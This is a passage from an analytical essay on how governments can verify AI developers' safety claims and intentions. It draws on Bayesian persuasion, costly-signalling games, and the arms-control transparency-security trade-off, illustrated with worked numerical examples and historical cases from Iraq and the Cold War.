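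In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if the chance reaches 50%. She would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% of defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, so he designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones look guilty. The judge works out that a defendant who looks guilty is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, though she knows that 70% are innocent.

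The investigation has not made her right more often. Without it, she would have acquitted everybody and been right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she is still right in 70, because she convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 of the innocent ones.

Now suppose a developer doesn't know whether its new model is dangerous and must design a test for a visiting government. The government thinks the chance of danger is 50%, and will accept the model if the chance falls to 20%. The test most likely to get the model accepted is one that all safe models and a quarter of dangerous models pass. Out of 80 such models, 40 are safe and pass, and 10 of the 40 dangerous ones also pass. The government accepts all 50, because only 20% of them are dangerous. A test that always told safe models from dangerous ones would have got only 40 accepted.

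The developer can truthfully say that its test has never failed a safe model. But the engineer needs to know what share of dangerous models would pass, which she could estimate by running the test on a model she knows is dangerous. It also helps if her government doesn't announce its 20% threshold, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't design a test that only just meets it.

The designer cannot change a rational audience's average belief, because the beliefs it would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average out to its starting belief. This is also true of the engineer, whom the failed test could reassure only because a refusal would have alarmed her. In the example, the government puts the chance of danger at 20% after a pass, which happens 62.5% of the time, and at 100% after a failure, which happens 37.5% of the time. The average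 is 50%, the same as before the test.

Two assumptions limit where the model applies. The first is that the designer knows no more than his audience when he designs the test. The model therefore fits a developer that is unsure about its own system better than a hostile host that knows its own intentions, because the hostile host's choice of test would itself be a clue. The second is that the designer can't hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic in some settings, such as drug trials that researchers must register in advance, and they prove that the designer never does better when he is free to conceal or distort the result. Registering safety tests in advance would be worthwhile because it would stop companies hiding bad results, but they could still write easy tests, so outsiders would also need a say in the design.

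### What a refusal is worth

Suppose the engineer asks to read the minutes of the meeting at which the company approved its current model, and the company refuses. Suppose also that hostile companies always refuse this request, and that benign ones refuse it 30% of the time because minutes may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Among 100 companies of each type, 130 would refuse, and 100 of those would be hostile. If the engineer initially thought the company was 50% likely to be hostile, the refusal raises that to 77%.

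The assumption that hostile companies always refuse is too strong, because it means that any company that agrees must be benign. If 10 in 100 hostile companies would agree after removing the awkward pages, a refusal raises the probability that a company is hostile to 75%, and agreement lowers it to about 13%.

The result depends mainly on how often benign companies refuse. If hostile ones always do, the figures are:

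- 5% of benign companies refuse: the suspicion rises to 95%.
- 30% refuse: it rises to 77%.
- 90% refuse: it rises to 53%.

If no benign company ever refused a request, a refusal would prove that a company was not benign, which is the unravelling argument again. The visitor's choice of request affects how many benign companies refuse. Few benign companies would hand over complete minutes to a rival's government, but more would hand over a page with the technical details blacked out, showing the date, the people present and the decision. Refusing the smaller request is therefore stronger evidence against a company. A visitor who asks for everything and gets nothing learns little, but may be tempted to report the refusal as damning.

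A second refusal would raise the suspicion from 77% to 92% if it were independent of the first. But one strict rule about documents could explain both refusals, in which case the second would add no evidence.

Many refusals also happen before the visit, when the two sides agree the programme. A company that removes the minutes from the list of topics beforehand has still refused the request, but with less embarrassment than if it had refused during the visit. The visit then goes smoothly because nobody has to refuse anything. The delegation should keep the first draft of its list and count the topics that were removed.

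### Evidence that is hard to fake

A view that the host chose is still informative if a hostile host would have had trouble producing it. Suppose the engineer thinks it equally likely that the company did and did not run the nerve-agent test before release, and the company chooses to show her the test records. If 90% of companies that ran the test could produce records this detailed, and 15% of companies that didn't run it could forge them, the records are six times as likely if the company ran the test. The probability that it didn't falls from 50% to 14%. If any competent company could forge the records in a week, they are about equally likely either way, and seeing them should barely change her estimate.

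The engineer should look for details that the company would have struggled to invent after learning she was coming. A test report is easy to write, but it is harder to forge an outside chemist's invoice for checking the answers, the product team's complaint about the delay, and the record of a bug fixed halfway through, and to make them all agree. She can make forgery more difficult by letting the company choose the project and then choosing the page or staff member herself. If the exhibit is a conversation with the model, a cryptographic proof like FlashProve's would be harder still to fake, even if the company had scripted the conversation.

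It is also harder for a host to mislead visitors when someone with opposite interests helps choose what they see. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes Froeb and Kobayashi's earlier model of a trial, in which both litigants select evidence that suits them and the jury treats what it sees as a random sample. When both sides produce evidence, the jury reaches the decision it would have reached with full information. A delegation might get part of this benefit by talking to a rival company, a former employee or a critical journalist before the visit. These sources would choose the worst stories as carefully as the host chooses the best ones, and the host would have to answer them. However, the delegation is in a weaker position than the jury, because a journalist has much less access to the company's records than the company does.

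When nobody can check a claim, the host may still be able to back it by agreeing to pay a penalty if it proves false. In Grossman's example, a car's build quality is hard to describe or verify, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down, so the seller can offer to pay the buyer if it does. A $10,000 guarantee costs the seller $1,000 on average if one car in ten breaks down and $5,000 if half do, so sellers of good cars can offer full cover much more cheaply. An AI company could similarly agree to pay a large sum if an undeclared project were discovered. This would work only if such projects were usually discovered and somebody could make the company pay. If a hostile company expects to be caught one time in 20, a $1 billion penalty has an expected cost of $50 million, which may be a small part of the cost of the project it is hiding.

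## Setting terms that a hostile developer would refuse

A hostile company that could easily afford the $1 billion penalty could also accept a visit on easy terms, and the visitor would learn nothing from its acceptance. Game theorists call an act a costly signal when a hostile player would lose more by doing it than a benign player would. A benign host need not lose anything.

In the earlier example, a company has 20 projects, two of them forbidden if it is hostile. The delegation proposes to inspect five at random, which gives it a 45% chance of finding a forbidden project at a hostile company. Suppose the visit would cost either type of company $300 million in leaked secrets, discovery would cost a hostile one a further $2 billion, and the foreign government's trust is worth $1 billion to both. A benign company gains $700 million by accepting. A hostile company has a 55% chance of winning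 the trust and a 45% chance of losing the $2 billion, so after the leaked secrets it would lose $650 million on average, and it refuses. The delegation would therefore learn the company's type from its reply, before any visit. If the company picks the five projects itself, the risk of discovery disappears and both types accept.

A hostile company would also accept the lottery if the government's trust were worth more than about $2.2 billion to it.

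Well-meaning and hostile developers can both make promises and friendly conversation without giving anything up. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a developer's statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. She suggests asking how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and whether sending it costs so much that a company could not compete.

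Talk can fail even between two sides with good intentions. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, model two countries that each get a slightly inaccurate reading of whether military technology favours striking first. A country whose reading favours a first strike will not cooperate. A country whose reading is just on the safe side won't cooperate either, because it worries that the other's is just on the dangerous side. The same worry then spreads to each safer reading in turn, until neither country cooperates, even if each is certain that the other is trustworthy and that the other trusts it. In many versions of the model, letting the countries talk first makes no difference. The result assumes that defecting is the safer choice for a country in doubt.

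### Kydd's two-round game

Taking a risk can reassure others when talk cannot. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the argument in a 2005 book, and Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned his model into a game people could play for money.

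Two players play two rounds, and in each round they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows their own type and the probability t that the other is benign, which Kydd calls trust. The second-round payoffs are as follows.

| | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Both defect | Only this player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign player | $1.00 | $0.67 | $0.33 | $0 |
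| Hostile player | $0.67 | $1.00 | $0.33 | $0 |

The first round pays the same amounts multiplied by α, so α measures the stakes of the first round relative to the second.

A hostile player does better by defecting in the last round, whatever the other does. A benign player does better by cooperating only if the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. So if trust is below 50% and the first round reveals nothing, two benign players will both defect in the second round and earn 33 cents each when they could have had a dollar.

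If benign players instead cooperate in the first round and hostile players defect, everyone learns everyone's type, and benign pairs earn their dollar. This pattern lasts only if neither type would gain by switching.

A hostile player who switched would be posing as benign. He would give up 33 cents times α in the first round, whether the other player cooperated or not. In return, if the other was benign, she would trust him in the second round and he would collect $1 where he would otherwise have had 33 cents. That extra 67 cents comes with probability t, so he doesn't bother to pose if

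α/3 ≥ 2t/3, which means α ≥ 2t

A benign player has the same 67 cents to gain in the second round, again with probability t. In the first round, cooperating earns her an extra 33 cents times α if the other player is benign and loses her the same amount if he is hostile. Her average cost is therefore α(1 − 2t)/3, and she cooperates if

α(1 − 2t)/3 ≤ 2t/3, which means α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

Put together, when trust is below one half, only benign players cooperate in the first round if

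2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

If t is one third, α must be between 0.67 and 2. At α = 1, posing as benign costs a hostile player 33 cents and brings him 22 cents on average, while cooperating costs a benign player 11 cents and brings her the same average amount.

When trust is below one half and the stakes are below the range, hostile players copy benign ones some of the time, so benign players trust a cooperative move only some of the time. If the stakes are above the range, even benign players are afraid to cooperate, and both types defect in both rounds. When trust is one half or more, the upper limit disappears because cooperating is a good bet for a benign player at any stakes. The lower limit remains, and below it both types cooperate in the first round. The benign players learn nothing from this and cooperate again in the second round, when the hostile ones exploit them.

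### What a visit puts at risk

In this formula, the first round is the visit and the second is the agreement meant to follow it, such as a mutual promise not to train models above a certain size. Then α compares what the host could lose if the visitors abuse the visit with what it could lose if the other side cheats on the agreement. These losses are easier to picture as months of technical lead. Suppose that a party that cheats on the agreement could gain 12 months on one that honors it.

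| Host's trust in the visitors | Values of α at which only a benign host accepts | Months of lead at risk on the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 to 0.25 | 2.4 to 3 |
| 20% | 0.40 to 0.67 | 4.8 to 8 |
| 33% | 0.67 to 2 | 8 to 24 |
| 40% | 0.80 to 4 | 9.6 to 48 |
| 50% | 1 or more | 12 or more |
| 67% | 1.33 or more | 16 or more |

An ordinary escorted tour puts much less at risk. If the host could lose three days of lead, α is about 0.008, and the tour would separate the types only if the host put the chance that its visitors were benign below half a per cent. In more normal cases, a hostile host would gladly hold the tour.

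Both limits come from the host's calculation, so the trust in the left-hand column is the host's trust in the visitors. (Yoder and Haynes give both players the same t, and Kydd found that unequal trust does not change his main conclusions.) A hostile host has more to gain from fooling visitors who will probably keep their word, so the lower limit rises with trust, and a delegation with a reputation for good faith should ask for more than one that its host suspects of spying.

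The delegation can also raise α by making the next step smaller. If the first agreement covers a single data centre and puts only three months of lead at risk, a host with 33% trust needs to risk between two and six months on the visit, instead of between 8 and 24. But Kydd's game has only two rounds. In a long series of small steps, a hostile host may behave well until it reaches one worth cheating on, so each step needs to offer something a hostile host would want to take immediately.

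The figures may be too demanding, because the game multiplies every payoff by the same α. A real delegation can choose terms that hurt a hostile host without making things worse for a benign one. For example, choosing projects by lot leaks about as much information as letting the company pick them.

### Too cheap to believe or too risky to send

Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars who think states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that terms exist in practice that a benign party would accept and a hostile one would refuse. If a gesture exposes the sender to little danger, hostile states will make it too, and if it exposes the sender to real danger, benign states will be too frightened to make it. They call this the Goldilocks problem because the conditions are almost never just right. By this reasoning, a company that fears its visitors are spies will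 keep its records closed whatever its intentions, and a company that opens them probably has nothing in them worth protecting. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2014) goes further and argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Kydd and three other scholars replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015).

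Kydd's answer to the Goldilocks problem is that the right stakes always exist. Both types lose the same amount when exploited, but only a hostile player gains from exploiting others, so a hostile player always gives up more by cooperating. In the formula, the upper limit is the lower limit divided by 1 − 2t. Because 1 − 2t is less than 1, the upper limit is always higher. Kydd concluded in his book that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

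The gap can be very small, though. α must fall between 0.20 and 0.25 at 10% trust, and between 0.0200 and 0.0204 at 1%. Nobody can estimate the stakes of a visit that precisely. So Kydd is right about perfectly informed players, but when trust is very low, the realists are close to right about players with imperfect information.

Other writers agree that reassurance is possible but think it is harder than Kydd's model suggests. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can reveal benign motives without endangering itself only if offensive and defensive weapons are easy to tell apart and neither has the advantage. If defense has the advantage, hostile states choose defensive weapons too, so that choice doesn't reveal benign motives. As Hickey argues, AI doesn't meet the first condition.

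Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares reassurance with threats. A leader who intends to fight loses nothing by saying so publicly, because he will never face the consequences of backing down. Reassurance usually hurts even honest states, because a state that cuts its forces to calm one rival is weaker against all the others. Similarly, a benign AI company that opens its records to one government may lose secrets to a competitor outside the talks.

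Yoder also points out that the receiver of a signal often can't tell which issue it is about. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the rising United States kept its tariffs high because it opposed an open world economy or because it was content to let Britain pay for one. The two countries turned out to want much the same things. A company that contributes little to shared safety testing may likewise be hostile or merely stingy. A hostile host will encourage the more innocent explanation and blame its refusals on something the visitor cares little about, such as commercial confidentiality.

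If a delegation offers to protect the company's secrets from third parties, a benign company risks less by hosting it. If the delegation also asks the company to explain in advance why it would withhold anything, the company will find it harder to invent a reason during the visit.

### How people played the game

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game the computer paired two players at random, assigned each a type, set trust at one third, one half or two thirds, and set α at one of six values from 0.2 to 2. After the first round the players guessed each other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and said how sure they were.

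The settings favoured cooperation. Under the theory, benign players should cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and every benign pair should cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18.

Higher stakes made cooperation more informative. Benign players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. About half of all players were benign, so these shares correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 0.7 and 0.2. The engineer who began at 50% suspicion would fall to a little over 40% after the lowest-stakes signal and to about 15% after the highest-stakes one. The players also trusted a cooperative partner more when that partner had taken a larger risk.

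But people cooperated much less than the theory predicted. Across all levels of trust, benign pairs cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at the best stakes. At low trust they failed 60–80% of the time, even with stakes in the middle of the scale. At high trust their best rate was 54%, although the theory predicted that all would succeed at any stakes. In an earlier trial at low trust, success also peaked at smaller stakes than the formula gives, which suggests that a host with little trust may need a smaller first step than the table of months implies.

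Some of the failure came from needless pessimism. In conditions where cooperating in the first round was the better choice, benign players defected 43% of the time. At high trust and α = 0.6, cooperating earned 91 cents on average and defecting earned 65. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated, and they gave less credit to a partner who had cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong as an account of rational states but may describe how some people behave.

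A visitor should therefore be slow to condemn a host for refusing good terms. If 43% of benign hosts refuse out of excessive fear and every hostile host refuses, a refusal raises the probability that a host is hostile from 50% to only 70%. Students playing for a dollar may not represent governments well, since a government can consult its intelligence service and take a month to decide. Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers might behave more as the theory predicts. But governments also have ministers who build careers on suspicion, and the experiment doesn't measure how much they would affect the decision.

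### Four ways for a host to pay

In Kydd's game, the cost of the host's signal is the risk it takes. Political scientists classify other costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added instalment costs and reducible costs to two older categories, tying hands and sunk costs.

| Kind of cost | When the host pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | A term of access that uses it |
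|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to admit inspectors at a day's notice |
| Sunk | Now | No | Stopping all training for a week so that visitors can examine the chips |
| Instalment | Later | No | Paying for a permanent inspectors' office on the site |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that the host gets back if no undeclared project comes to light |

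*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of signal to AI. Its examples included public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification and accounting for the chips in data centres (instalment costs), and investment in interpretable models (reducible costs). It warned that officials may misread signals and that transparency conflicts with privacy and security.

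A list like this helps a negotiator think of terms to ask for, but it doesn't show whether a hostile developer would refuse them. A hostile developer also wants its models to work, so it might build the testing facility anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes the same point about research into making models obey their specifications, which is a weak signal of a developer's intentions because developers would do much of it regardless.

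#### When the prize is vast

Patell and Guest argue that sunk and instalment costs cannot reveal a host's intentions if it expects AI to give it an overwhelming advantage over its rivals. Suppose that a rival will attack unless the host reassures it. Let w be the host's loss from the war and G what a hostile host would gain by overrunning its rivals later. A benign host would accept costs of up to w to avoid the war. A hostile host would accept up to w + G, because peace also gives it the chance to win G. If w is 10 and G is 50, a benign host would accept up to 10 and a hostile one up to 60, so any cost high enough to deter the hostile host would also deter the benign one.

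This result differs from Kydd's because the two models give a hostile player different options. In Kydd's first round, a hostile player who cooperates gives up something he could take immediately. Patell and Guest's hostile host has nothing to take until it has the advantage, so it loses only the payment by waiting. In Kydd's terms, the later prize is so large that α is close to zero. Whether the pessimistic model applies depends on how the host sees its prospects. A company that expects rivals to match it within a year is closer to Kydd's case.

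Tying hands and reducible costs work by changing what the host will want to do later. If breaking its word would cost the host more than G, even a hostile host will keep it. The visitors still won't know which type they are dealing with, but they have less need to know. It is hard to make the cost that large because, under the power shift problem, the host may soon outgrow most penalties. Patell and Guest also find that these costs do separate the types in one case, when a hostile host fears being overtaken so much that it would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it cannot use.

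#### Applying the costs to a visit

A term of access is least useful when it is merely expensive, because it costs a hostile host as much as a benign one. If an hour of one chip is worth $2, a host that stops 100,000 chips for a week loses about $34 million, whatever its intentions. The pause becomes informative if the visitors use the week to look for traces of an undeclared training run, because a hostile host then risks something that a benign one doesn't. Pure sunk costs are rare, and a gesture that looks like one often has another effect, so the engineer should ask what that effect is.

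An instalment cost is also more useful if each instalment carries a risk of exposure. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building it is a sunk cost, and protecting and staffing it, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year, is an instalment cost. Any large company can afford the running costs of an inspectors' office. But if the inspectors draw five of the 20 projects by lot every quarter, a hostile company that keeps both forbidden projects running has about a 9% chance of getting through a year undetected. As Quek notes, a sender can stop paying some kinds of instalment. A host might expel the inspectors once it no longer needs their good opinion, though the expulsion would at least warn their government.

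A benign host gives up little by tying its hands with a public promise, but this works only if some audience will punish it for breaking the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. An AI company has audiences with more reason to care, such as business customers who rely on its safety claims and staff who could resign. A delegation might therefore ask the company to publish the terms to these audiences before the visit. The promise should also be exact, since "We will admit inspectors to any building at a day's notice" leaves less room for excuses than "we welcome dialogue".

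Of the four, a deposit is probably the most promising for a visit. Suppose the host deposits $2 billion with a third party for a year and loses it if inspectors report an undeclared project. If inspectors would find one at a hostile company 45% of the time, that company expects to lose $900 million. If they would wrongly accuse a benign company 5% of the time, that company expects to lose $100 million. Both also lose a year's interest, about $100 million at 5%, so the deposit costs a hostile company roughly $1 billion and a benign one $200 million. Careless inspectors would narrow the difference, so a benign host has good reason to insist on a right of appeal.

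Patell and Guest discuss escrow on the scale of states, and find three practical difficulties:

- If the host gets the deposit back on a fixed date, a hostile host can wait for the date.
- Governments may refuse to deposit enough to matter, and a sum that is large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made rich.
- A host that has become powerful enough to overrun its rivals may be able to take the deposit back by force.

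One proposal is for a country to keep many of its AI chips in a place it does not control and use them remotely. It could leave them there indefinitely as a deposit because it could still use them, and whoever held the chips could seize or destroy them if the country broke its commitments. Governments have almost no experience with such arrangements.

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. This is encouraging for a delegation with little bargaining power. But the experiments measured how much people believed a signal, and a hostile host can exploit belief that a small deposit doesn't justify. The engineer should still work out what the deposit would cost each type of developer.

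#### Making the reward smaller

A delegation that can't make its terms harder for a hostile developer to accept can try to reduce what that developer gains by being trusted. Yoder describes this kind of approach for states facing a rising power, in which they continue limited containment however well the other side behaves. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, since it will meet some opposition anyway.

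If the government's trust is worth $3 billion to the company with 20 projects, the lottery no longer deters a hostile company, which would gain $450 million on average by accepting. The government could reduce that reward by announcing that it will keep its export controls and its own monitoring whatever the delegation finds. If the reward fell to $1.5 billion, a hostile company would lose $375 million on average by accepting, so it would refuse. A benign company would still gain $1.2 billion by accepting, after allowing for the $300 million in leaked secrets.

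## How much access a developer can safely give

In the lottery example, the visit costs even a benign company $300 million in leaked secrets. If the leak cost more than the trust was worth, the benign company would refuse the visit too, and the delegation could learn nothing about the company's intentions from its refusal.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts this problem at the centre of arms control. Rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016), yet they seldom agree. Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove it isn't cheating can let inspectors in. But inspectors who can see whether a base holds forbidden weapons may also see how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

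In their model, one state, the host, may arm, and another, the visitor, may monitor it. For an AI developer, "arming" could mean training a forbidden model. In each period the visitor either offers a settlement of their dispute or takes a costly action against the host, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The host decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to work secretly on arming, which costs money and may fail. The visitor gets a signal that can miss secret work but never raises a false alarm. If the work succeeds, both sides learn of it, and the visitor has to offer better terms from then on.

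Opening up makes secret work easier to detect. It may also improve the visitor's prospects in a conflict and worsen the host's.

Without an agreement, the host stays closed and arms. Coe and Vaynman point out in an appendix that it stays closed because an open host would be easier to attack and so would get worse offers. It isn't trying to hide the arming, which the visitor already expects.

### An agreement without visits

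Sometimes satellites and spies see enough for an agreement to work while the host stays closed. Coe and Vaynman show that this is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is how much the host values the next period compared with this one. At 0.95, a dollar next period is worth 95 cents now.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds.
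- τ is the chance that the visitor detects one period of secret work.
- S is what the agreement saves the two sides together, compared with what they would have if it collapsed. It is also the most the visitor can offer the host for keeping the agreement.
- k is the cost of one period of secret work.
- W is what the host could expect from a conflict once it had armed, which decides how good a settlement it could then demand.
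- V is what the host gets if the visitor catches and punishes it.

The left side is a cheating host's expected loss. The host loses the reward S if the work succeeds, because everyone then knows it cheated, or if the work fails and the visitor detects the cheating. The right side is the host's expected gain minus the cost of the work.

Suppose, using invented figures, that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1 and W − V = 3. The right side is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.235, and the left side is 0.095 + 0.855τ. So the agreement works if τ is at least 0.14/0.855, or about 0.16.

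A 16% chance of detection per period is not much. A host that kept cheating until it either succeeded or got caught would succeed about 40% of the time, and success would be worth three times as much as the whole saving from the agreement. The agreement still holds because the host would be giving up a reliable reward for a risky prize. The required chance changes a good deal with the assumptions, though:

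| Change to the example | Detection chance needed per period |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The agreement saves twice as much (S = 2) | 3% |
| Secret work succeeds twice as fast (λ = 0.2) | 43% |
| Success is worth twice as much (W − V = 6) | 50% |
| The saving and the prize are both ten times as large | 22% |
| Success stays secret, so the host also keeps its reward | 27% |

The last row isn't in Coe and Vaynman's model. They assume that a newly armed state will reveal its strength to use it in bargaining. That is reasonable for a missile but less so for an AI model that breaks into a rival's networks, because the rival could start fixing its networks as soon as it learned of the model.

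*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, is more hopeful. It argues that each state would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so, because even the winner might lose control of the system or provoke a war. An agreement would then be so beneficial that verification could be far from perfect. In the formula, this benefit is a large S. But a government that expects the winner to dominate the world will also put a large value on W, and the two roughly cancel out, as in the row where both the saving and the prize grow tenfold. The argument therefore depends on whether governments believe that winning is dangerous for the winner.

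### What changes when the host opens up

If satellites and spies don't make detection likely enough, the host can raise the chance by admitting visitors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if visits exposed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. The host could allow more access until detection was likely enough, without ever needing to make it certain.

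When visits also expose things besides compliance, the host must give enough access that the visitor is likely enough to detect cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the visitor would rather attack or race ahead than keep the agreement (the security requirement). Coe and Vaynman express the upper limit by adding what the visitor could get by attacking the open host to what the host could get by shutting the visitor out and arming. If the sum exceeds the total value of peace, no settlement can satisfy both sides.

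With the figures above, visits can improve the visitor's prospects in a conflict by at most 0.75. Suppose that satellites and spies give a 6% chance of detection, and that each percentage point added by visits shifts the likely result of a conflict by 0.02 in the visitor's favor. Then any amount of access that brings the chance of detection to between 19% and 44% will support an agreement. (The minimum has risen from 16% because a host weakened by visits has more to gain from arming.) But if each point shifts the result by 0.05, the visitor needs a 29% chance of detection and the maximum is 21%. No amount of access is then both enough for the visitor and safe for the host, so they miss an agreement that both would have preferred.

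The trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to permitted work, because checks then have to be more intrusive. It is also worse when many unrelated secrets are kept near that activity. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so inspectors can monitor a ban on producing nuclear material without seeing much else. Monitoring a ban on turning that material into bombs would take them into military bases.

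### Iraq, battleships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that no longer existed.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his life. The United States was supporting coup plotters and rebels against him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with the plotters. The inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which ran his bodyguard and had concealed the weapons programmes. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were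 to places of this kind. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be protecting himself. In a 2006 review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA faulted its analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

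The officials who distrusted Iraq had good reason to, however. It had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to start again once sanctions ended. But they were wrong to treat its refusals as further evidence, because the same office guarded weapons secrets and other secrets, and Iraq would have refused with or without weapons. A visitor can check for this by listing the places a host has closed and asking what else the host keeps there.

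Some scholars argue that no inspections could have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors at every plausible site could have proved it at a small fraction of the cost of the war. American investigators did something similar after the invasion, when Saddam no longer had a say.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. The Allies had already used intrusive supervision in defeated Germany, and both Britain and France thought that it worked. Britain refused to accept it at home because it would have revealed that British stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the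 Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials considered the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets in nearly every arms negotiation. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar. The two sides later agreed on much narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Negotiators knew that some violations could go undetected. Soviet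 leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The Soviet example shows that a host can reduce its fears by examining them, but also that officials may cite security when they are only afraid of embarrassment. Records of officials worrying about espionage therefore don't prove that this fear stopped an agreement. Other scholars blame domestic politics for failed agreements. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. The rivalries they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but they chose these cases for variety, and the figure doesn't measure how much arming the trade-off caused.

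### What visitors could learn at an AI developer

The information that would best confirm a claim about how a company trained its model is often what its competitors most want, including the training data, the algorithms and the weights. Casual remarks can also help competitors, and an escort can't undo the disclosure. If an engineer mentions that her team spent four months on a method and gave it up, a visitor from a rival company can save his own team those four months.

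Visitors also see how the company protects itself. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that inspectors who enter a data centre only to check how much computing power it holds could learn which hardware and security systems it uses and where they are vulnerable. That would help anyone who later wanted to steal the weights or sabotage the site. Bucknall and colleagues also consider the risk that a rival who helps build verification equipment could hide a backdoor in it that lets the rival fake compliance. They suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying people who find flaws.

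To check that people outside the product team ran the nerve-agent test, the engineer needs their names and some time with them. A foreign intelligence service could use those names to choose whom to recruit, threaten or hack, and a competitor could use them to choose whom to hire.

Two benign companies may therefore restrict visitors to very different degrees. A company that publishes much of its research and has no military customers reveals little by opening a data centre to visitors. A company that runs classified government work alongside its other work may have to keep visitors out of the whole building. Coe and Vaynman expect a similar difference between states, since inspections reveal less about a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites.

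The trade-off is severe for general-purpose AI because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is spreading through the whole economy. Biotechnology has the same problem. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The convention still has no standing inspection system, though disagreements between governments over export controls and biodefence were also obstacles.

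*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that limits on AI in general are unlikely to succeed, but argues that limits on superintelligence have a better chance. It says that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which are easy to tell apart from most civilian ones, and that a state could keep military AI out of them so that inspectors would see little beyond the project itself. This approach would fail if developers learned to train superintelligence at many small sites or with much less computing power.

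### Showing a fact without exposing a secret

#### Managed access

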